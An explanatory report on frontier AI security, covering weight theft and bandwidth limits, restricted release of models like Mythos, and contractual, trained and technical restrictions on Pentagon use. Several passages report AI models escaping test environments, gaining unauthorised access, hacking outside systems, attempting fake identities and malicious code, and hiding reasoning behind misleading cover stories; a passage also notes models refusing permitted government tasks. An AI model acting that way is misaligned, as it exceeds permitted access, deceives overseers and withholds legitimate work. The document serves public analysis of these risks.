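| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
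| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A developer at SL2 keeps weights only on servers, never on personal devices, and logs all sensitive access. These measures do not protect against its own employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. To reach SL3, the developer reduces the number of people with access and has the rest use the weights through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and a ban on personal devices near the machines.

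Even SL4 may not stop a leading state. RAND defines it as security against the kind of operation that such states can carry out more than 100 times a year. If a state made stealing one company's weights a top priority, the company would need SL5, which might also fail. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation.

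RAND warned in a 2024 study that if AI advanced rapidly, developers would have to invest far more in security than they seemed likely to. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the study's lead author, has since called for a national effort to reach the top security level. The proposal would make little sense if companies could easily reach that level alone.

The framework relies on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much less about states than about ordinary criminals. RAND thinks it may be underestimating the threat, partly because capable states probably have methods that outsiders don't know about.

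Every organisation that holds a copy of the weights is another target. Suppose the developer, two cloud providers and the ministry each hold one, and each has a 5% chance of losing it in a given year. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets out is:

1 − 0.95^4 = 18.5%

The 5% is only an illustration, but it shows why a developer might hesitate to put its best model on a customer's network, even if it trusts the customer to respect its restrictions.

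### Why file size helps the defender

Weights are among the largest files a company owns, while the text a model produces is tiny. A defender can therefore let the answers out while making it very slow to copy the weights over the network. The time a thief needs is:

time = size of the weights / outbound data rate

The table gives this time for weights the size of Kimi K3's.

| Outbound rate | Time to copy 2.8 terabytes |
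|---|---|
| 1.25 gigabytes per second | 37 minutes |
| 12.5 megabytes per second | 2.6 days |
| 360 kilobytes per second | 90 days |
| 20 kilobytes per second | 4.4 years |

The slowest rate is enough for a small installation. If sixteen chips serve 100 agents, each producing 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, they produce 20 kilobytes per second in total. Even if a defender allowed twice that rate, a thief would need more than two years to copy the weights, and by then the model would be badly out of date.

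The right limit also depends on how quickly the defender notices a theft, and detection can be slow. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, one of Anthropic's models got into a real computer system during a security test in April 2026, and the company did not notice for roughly three months. That was not a theft of weights, but if a thief went unnoticed for as long, the limit would have to be below 360 kilobytes per second to keep a complete copy from getting out.

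A limit on the whole company's traffic would be far too loose to prevent theft. At four bytes per token, the 40 trillion tokens that Fireworks processes each day come to 160 terabytes, or 57 copies of Kimi K3's weights. A thief who could hide a transfer equal to 1% of that traffic would have the full file in less than two days. The limits therefore have to apply to single machines or small groups of them, close to where the weights are.

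Bandwidth limits are easiest to apply to machines that only answer prompts. Research and training systems need faster connections because they move huge files between machines. A thief might also accept a compressed copy that works slightly less well, and a copy half the size takes half the time to transfer. Bandwidth limits don't stop an employee from walking out with a hard drive, so RAND also recommends guards, searches and device bans.

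These limits do not protect trade secrets very well either. Two thousand pages of plain text, at 3,000 characters a page, come to 6 megabytes, which someone could copy out in five minutes even at 20 kilobytes per second.

### Known leaks and thefts

The best-known leak of model weights involved Meta's first Llama models. Meta announced them in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, or 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which takes about three hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Meta could ask websites to remove copies but could not recover the ones people had already saved. That July, Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2.

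Mistral, a French developer, had a similar problem in January 2024, when its chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. RAND cites these two cases as evidence that one, or arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. Both leaks happened after the developer had given copies of the weights to people outside the company.

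Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, was prosecuted for stealing trade secrets. He took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, and prosecutors said he uploaded it to his personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The material described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Prosecutors said the thefts began while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him.

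A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024, almost two years after the first thefts. In January 2026 a trial jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria let the trade-secret convictions stand but overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

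Each of those counts carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). That is a mild punishment for stealing secrets that could be worth far more to a competitor. In October, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer* (Hess, 2026) reported that the US government had also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding. Ding is appealing the conviction.

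In 2026 developers also disclosed break-ins by their own models. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, because an outside company's test environment had internet access by mistake. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models used an unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's internal security did not contribute to the three incidents, but it lists models hacking their way out of its systems as a risk alongside the theft of weights. Limits on outbound data would slow a model trying to copy itself, just as they would slow a human thief.

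The number of public cases is a poor guide to the number of thefts. The Llama leak became known because someone posted the files publicly. Ding's methods were clumsy, and Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A competent intelligence service would try to leave no trace and run a stolen model on its own machines. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most attacks by well-resourced states never became public.

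Outsiders could not easily detect such a theft from its results either, because a sudden improvement in a rival's model could also come from distillation or good research.

### How secure developers say they are

Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which is describing its own defences and withholds some information to avoid helping attackers. Security elsewhere may be uneven. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. That practice would fall short of SL2.

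Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026, partly because Mythos Preview was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Data can then leave only by routes the company has approved, so defenders have far fewer connections to watch. The precautions are sensible, but it is a little worrying that a leading developer was still putting them in place in 2026.

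Anthropic's aims are also well short of SL5. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal of being highly protected against "most attackers" who try to steal weights, and admits that the company cannot promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Anthropic hopes to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own.

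At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text. The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Amodei said the company was not reacting to a safety or security incident, or to credible signs of one. Doing the security work first makes sense, because the new weights don't exist until training begins.

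Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on making models more capable.

Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause set Anthropic back less than the announcement implied.

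### What strict security costs

Security measures slow research down when they stop people from sharing code, moving files or running experiments freely. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to test how much they reduced productivity, and it planned to start running models in such environments soon.

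The November delay seems to have set progress back by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect.

A rough calculation shows when such a delay is worthwhile for a developer that cares only about its lead. Let s be the delay, L the lead that a theft would wipe out, and Δp the reduction in the probability of theft. The delay is worth it if:

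Δp × L > s

For a developer with a six-month lead, security work that sets it back by 2.5 days has to cut the probability of theft by only about 1.4 percentage points to justify the delay. If the developer loses all six weeks, the work has to cut the probability by about 23 points. On Lifland's estimate, the delay seems worthwhile provided the security work has more than a slight effect. Counting the harm that a thief could do with the model, which this calculation leaves out, would strengthen the case for security.

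Reaching SL4 or SL5 would be far more disruptive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting training methods at the top levels could require isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some researchers would refuse to work that way. Splitting information among separate teams also makes it harder for teams to notice mistakes in each other's work.

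Strict security could also concentrate power. Large companies can afford secure data centres more easily than small ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some measures to need government support, which could make developers more dependent on the state. If only a handful of employees know what the most capable model can do, fewer people can object to how the company or the government uses it.

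Weak security is a bad way to spread access to frontier models. The Llama leak gave the public access to the weights, but a state that stole a frontier model would probably keep it to itself. The public would still have no access, and another powerful owner would have the model without the developer being able to supervise its use. A developer that wants to spread access can test the model for dangerous abilities, then publish the weights or sell the model more widely.

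Knowledge concentrated inside the company is a harder problem. Amodei wants the law to require independent evaluators inside frontier companies, with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could report on what the company is doing without taking the weights out of the building. The company would also have to trust more insiders, so the evaluators should probably use the same copy-resistant software as its own researchers.

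## Releasing a capability only to selected users

Once a developer has secured a model, it still has to decide who may use it. This choice matters most for abilities that help both attackers and defenders. If a model can find flaws in software, the software's owner can use it to fix them and a criminal can use it to break in. Under restricted release, the developer makes the model available only to users or organisations it has approved, usually so that defenders can finish their repairs before attackers get anything comparable.

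A stricter policy is internal-only use, in which nobody outside the company can use the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gives an example from August, in which Anthropic's staff heavily used a model called Model 2 for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions, so a company may keep a model internal simply because it is an experiment.

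A looser policy is general release with safeguards, under which anyone can become a customer but the developer blocks or diverts certain requests. A developer can use both policies for the same model, screening requests under general release and customers under restricted release.

### Who could use Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model for defence, finding and fixing flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and promised a public report on the results within 90 days.

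In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project would expand to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The list of partners then changed several times.

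| Date in 2026 | Who could use the newest Mythos model |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, once they met the security requirements |
| 12 June | No customers, because of a US government order |
| 26 June | More than 100 US institutions, with the government's permission |
| 6 October | Security teams that qualify under a programme with three levels of access |
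| 9 November | Vetted security teams and life scientists |

The November models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, share one underlying model and differ mainly in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It planned to switch off only the biology and chemistry classifiers for approved biologists, who would still be unable to use the model for hacking. Anthropic can therefore offer several levels of access without training a separate model for each. But the classifiers are not part of the weights, so a thief who stole the weights would get something much closer to Mythos than to Fable.

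Most customers would notice little difference between Mythos and Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a test of scientific work, and attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. The difference is much larger in hacking. The classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress in Anthropic's June tests, though those tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

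The 30-day data retention rule for Fable 5 also covers Mythos by default, but Anthropic is preparing a system that would monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, some approved security customers can keep their existing agreements that Anthropic will store none of their data when they use Mythos 5.2. These customers are among the least restricted, and Anthropic would have less evidence to examine if one of them misused the model.

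### OpenAI's approved-access programmes

OpenAI began a similar programme a month after Anthropic. According to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that summarises press reports, OpenAI started giving GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small group of vetted security teams on 7 May. OpenAI had trained this version to be more permissive about security work, whereas Anthropic gives approved users the same model with fewer filters. Sam Altman had dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing" days before OpenAI's programme began.

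Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported at the start of September that OpenAI would soon release GPT-6 Astra broadly but would at first limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. OpenAI said the model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

### Whether the head start works

The argument for restricting a model like Mythos has four premises:

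1. The model has an ability that could do serious harm.
2. Defenders can use the same ability to prevent some of that harm.
3. Attackers do not have it in the meantime.
4. Defenders can do enough before attackers catch up.

There is good evidence that the ability is dangerous. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user account into complete control of a machine. The maintainers have patched all of these. OpenAI's later decision to restrict Astra's cyber abilities makes it hard to dismiss the danger as Anthropic's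 marketing, though Altman had a point that frightening claims can help sell a model.

Defenders used their head start. By 2 June, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. To clear 10,000 flaws in the three months before September, the partners would have had to fix about 3,300 a month, or about 67 per partner. Many partners now also use Mythos Preview to write patches, but somebody still has to check that each patch works and doesn't break anything else.

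A patch protects only the people who install it, and it can help attackers by revealing where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed. A developer that gives defenders a powerful tool for finding flaws therefore also needs to help them distribute patches quickly.

It is less clear whether attackers lacked the ability. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil the restricted Mythos models. But on 9 June, only nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public behind classifiers. An external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak (one that works very broadly) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

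The US government suspended both models on 12 June over a much narrower jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. An honest programmer would ask the same thing. Classifiers that block such requests stop defenders from using the model for this work, but allowing the requests lets an attacker collect the flaws it finds. Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them. That is a reasonable defence of Fable's safeguards, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could do everything Mythos could.

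Attackers may also have had access to other models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported in June that two security evaluations showed Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. AISI's more detailed tests, which found a lag of four to seven months, are more convincing.

The full head start lasted about five months at most, because Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had released GLM-5.3 by September. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai is only one company, but access to one such model is enough for a criminal.

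Defenders probably couldn't repair everything Mythos found in five months, but every flaw they fixed is one fewer for later models to exploit, so even a short head start is useful. Restricting access is worthwhile if the repairs are worth more than what everyone else loses by waiting. For Mythos they probably were, because the public waited only nine weeks for Fable and the partners maintained software that hundreds of millions of people use.

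### Government influence over the list

When a developer chooses which customers get access, a government may want to change the list. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House told Anthropic in the spring that it opposed expanding access to a total of about 120 organisations. It cited security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic answered that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The objection was informal and seems to have delayed the expansion without preventing it. When Anthropic announced the 150 new organisations in June, it said it had worked closely with the government for several weeks.

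On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order on powerful AI models. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the order told officials to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose them. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

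Ten days later the government used a mandatory power anyway, issuing an order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which also cover sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of these controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

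The order gave the Commerce Department control over who could regain access. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June to allow "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported that these partners were more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies.

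The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but the government still influenced who could use Mythos 5. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the model was available to selected US organisations with the government's approval. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about its other partners, so foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait. If the ministry in the earlier example belonged to one of their governments, its access would have depended on the goodwill of both the US government and Anthropic.

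Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked, but not ordered, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. The US government had not made such a request before a launch until then. OpenAI first released the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), even though it judged that the model fell below its own "critical" cyber threshold. OpenAI argued that the process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including cyberdefenders.

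OpenAI released GPT 5.6 more widely on 9 July, after more government testing. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that a White House official told Axios "no such permission is required or granted". That was legally correct, but the request had come only 13 days after the order against Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to worry about what might happen if it refused.

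The administration still had not published its framework by 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and says it is unclear which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. If the framework is unpublished, a company left off the list cannot know what it would have to change to be added.

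### Favoured companies and unverifiable claims

Restricted release can give the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, sell security products and could use Mythos Preview months before smaller security companies could apply for access. The model also set record scores on several coding tests, so partners gained early experience with a tool useful well beyond security.

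Some of this favouritism is hard to avoid, because Apple, Google and Microsoft control software that billions of people use, and only they can issue official fixes for much of it. But Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Wingrove and Metz reported that about 200 firms had Mythos through Project Glasswing in June, which is at most 0.1% of that number. Letting security teams apply, as Anthropic has done since October, is fairer than inviting partners.

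Outsiders also can't easily check a developer's claims about a model they can't use. Anthropic partly addressed this with Mythos Preview by publishing a cryptographic hash for many flaws that were still unpatched. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. The code reveals nothing useful about the document's contents, but changing even one letter of the document would produce a different code. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had the same document in April.

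A matching hash does not show how serious the flaw was, whether the model found it without help, or how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Comparisons between companies can also be uninformative. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a hacking benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but according to a footnote, each laboratory's score comes from different tasks. Independent testers such as AISI need access to the restricted version to settle such questions.

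### Models kept inside the company

Even approved customers cannot use the strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, Mills reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks also feared that executives would put profits first.

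They are concerned partly because a model's written reasoning has become a less reliable warning sign. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story". If so, a developer could test a model, find nothing wrong and still be mistaken about how it would behave.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was also responsible for how it trained models and used them itself.

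Incidents in 2026 support Anthropic on this. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Mythos 5. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but the developer still has to run it for testing or research, which is when these incidents happened.

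Internal-only use also gives up the main benefit of restricted release, because outside defenders cannot use the model to repair their software. Some people think companies could keep their best models to themselves and sell products built with them in fields such as science and mathematics, which would give customers some of the benefits without direct access. But the company would choose which problems to use the models on, and it might not choose to fix a hospital's vulnerable software.

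## What contracts, training and technical controls can each prevent

Once a developer has chosen its customers, it still has to limit what they do with the model, and it can use three kinds of restriction. A contractual restriction is a customer's promise not to use the model for certain purposes. A trained restriction is a tendency to refuse certain requests that the developer builds into the weights. Technical controls work outside the weights and let the developer monitor or interrupt use, for example by screening prompts or closing accounts.

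### How each kind works

The ministry in the earlier examples could sign a contract that forbids mass surveillance and then carry out mass surveillance anyway. The contract would not stop an official from typing the request, and the developer would find out only if somebody told it or it could read the prompts. The developer could then end the contract, sue, or decline to supply the next version. Suing a government over classified work is difficult because the government controls most of the evidence.

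Contracts can restrict uses based on facts the model never receives, which is a big advantage. Anthropic's two prohibitions for the Pentagon, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, both depend on such facts. A request to summarise one person's phone records looks the same whether it belongs to a criminal investigation or to a programme that covers ten million people. Similarly, a request to pick out vehicles in a drone image doesn't show whether a person or a computer will then decide to fire.

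Training is a poor way to enforce those two prohibitions for the same reason, but it works well against blatant requests and careless users. It needs no cooperation from the customer, and it still has an effect on a network the developer cannot reach. The developer gets no report of what the model refused or allowed, though, and a determined user can keep trying. If the model refuses a request with probability r, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

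1 − r^n

A model that refuses 99% of the time has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who rewords the request after each refusal may need far fewer.

Someone who holds a model's weights can also retrain it to remove its refusals. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the usual safety training, to test how dangerous their abilities could be.

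Technical controls are the only restriction that can show a developer a breach as it happens. They can also reveal patterns, such as ten million requests from one customer to summarise phone records, when a single request would mean little. If someone else hosts the model, this works only if the host runs the developer's filters and shares the results.

### Claude Gov on the Pentagon's networks

Anthropic uses all three kinds of restriction for commercial Claude, but relies mostly on the contract for Claude Gov. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy still contained the two prohibitions, but Anthropic could neither monitor nor enforce them by technical means.

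Anthropic's reasons for the prohibitions were partly technical. In its legal complaint, quoted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, Anthropic said it had never tested Claude for either use and was not confident that Claude would work reliably in autonomous warfare. A contract suits that kind of limit better than training does, because a model trained to refuse everything resembling a battlefield task would also refuse a lot of permitted work.

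A cleared inspector could use the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitoring tool records to count the riskiest prompts, investigate them and report to Congress without showing Anthropic any secrets. The contract's biggest gap is that nobody outside the department and its contractors can see a breach. An inspector would fill that gap, but the court's findings mention no such arrangement.

A developer could also try to keep control of a disconnected copy by packaging it with software that stops working unless the developer renews a licence key. Good engineers could probably remove the lock, and few armed forces would accept one on a system they need in a war. In April, Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* that Anthropic had told an appeals court it had no such mechanism.

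That court, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, paid more attention to training. In September it upheld one of the Pentagon's findings that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a supplier whose product endangers national security systems. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested.

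The department can refuse a new version or choose when to install it, but the longer it refuses, the further its model falls behind the newest ones. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the newest models can handle software tasks about ten times as long as those a year-old model can handle (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

The appeals court majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The department's own testing gives it some protection against this. If none of 3,000 realistic test prompts produces a refusal, the true refusal rate is probably below 0.1%, because a model with that rate would answer all 3,000 only about 5% of the time. But at 100,000 prompts a day, even a 0.1% rate would mean 100 daily refusals. The tests also provide little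 evidence about situations the testers did not think to include.

The two courts' factual points are compatible, because the California court described copies already in use and the appeals court was concerned with future versions. Every developer shapes the future versions of its own models, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

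The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more broadly, in support of the government, that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or set conditions on access creates an operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. This is right, since any control strong enough to stop a forbidden use could also stop a permitted one by mistake, but the argument applies much more strongly to hosted models than to Claude Gov.

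### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into its AI contracts. Under such a term, the department must still follow the law and its own policies, though it can rewrite the policies. The developer loses the right to forbid uses the law allows. The government's lawyers become the first judges of what is lawful, and a court may never review their opinion if the programme is secret.

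| Supplier | Permitted use | Limits in the agreement | Control over safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | Most national security work | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | None after delivery |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and human control of weapons where existing rules require it | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" |
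| Google | Any lawful government purpose, according to press reports | Reportedly, no domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Google reportedly adjusts them at the government's request |
| xAI | Lawful uses, according to press reports | None apparent | Not public |

OpenAI has published the most detail. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes parts of the contract, which the company agreed to on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired.

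OpenAI's weapons clause bars the department from letting the model direct autonomous weapons on its own only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. The department's directive on such weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban them. OpenAI argues that later changes to the rules cannot loosen the contract, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. But the published text gives a version date only for that directive, in a sentence about testing.

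The surveillance clause became stricter within days. The original text ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March, after further talks with the department, OpenAI announced an added ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data that the government buys from companies. US agencies have bought such data without warrants, so a plain "any lawful use" term would probably allow them to run it through a model. Anthropic had raised this problem in its own negotiations, arguing that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

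The added text covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it could still allow monitoring of foreigners that also picks up Americans. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

OpenAI relies more on technical control than on these clauses. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, and it says it can run and update classifiers to check that the department respects its limits. If this works as described, OpenAI could detect and block breaches that Anthropic would not have seen.

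Keeping the model in the cloud prevents the department from installing it on a drone. But the model could still choose targets for an officer who spends a second approving each one. It could also direct a drone by radio, though an enemy could jam the signal.

OpenAI also promises to keep security-cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". They might notice misuse that a classifier misses. But they could not lawfully describe classified work to colleagues without clearances, so OpenAI's leaders might have to decide whether to end the contract on the word of a few employees. Ending the contract is the only remedy for a breach that OpenAI mentions.

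OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. OpenAI's technical controls seem much stronger than Anthropic's were, but Anthropic's written prohibition on autonomous warfare was stronger because it did not depend on what other rules required. Outsiders cannot judge how well OpenAI's controls work on a classified system.

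Google's terms seem to give the Pentagon more freedom. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the two sides agreed that Google's models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto over how the government uses them. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that the reported wording comes from a single anonymous source and that Google has not confirmed it.

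Even a binding version would leave open how much oversight is appropriate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to pass a "five-second rule" for AI weapons. It argues that a person with less time than that rubber-stamps the machine's decision. Five seconds may be too short for a difficult target, but an inspector could at least check whether a fixed minimum was met.

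Google's promise to adjust its safety settings also weakens a restriction that would otherwise work without the customer's cooperation. If the model or a filter refuses a lawful request, the department can ask Google to change it. That is sensible when a hospital agency wants help with a dangerous virus, but it leaves Google with little more than persuasion when the request is for lawful surveillance that the company would prefer not to support.

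Less is public about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Next Web says it signed "without apparent restrictions". *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* (So, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that both xAI and OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's demands. OpenAI's published terms show that a company could accept those demands and still keep some limits.

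In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The law firm Jones Walker notes that the announcement did not give enough detail to compare the suppliers' safeguards. Some suppliers may have technical limits that are as effective as Anthropic's written prohibitions, and others may have no limits beyond the law.

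The Senate bill that Vincent describes would improve oversight of the suppliers more than oversight of the Pentagon. Companies with large AI contracts would have to report stolen weights to the Pentagon within 72 hours and worrying model behaviour within seven days. Neither the companies nor the public would learn from these reports how the Pentagon uses the models.

### Contractors and open weights

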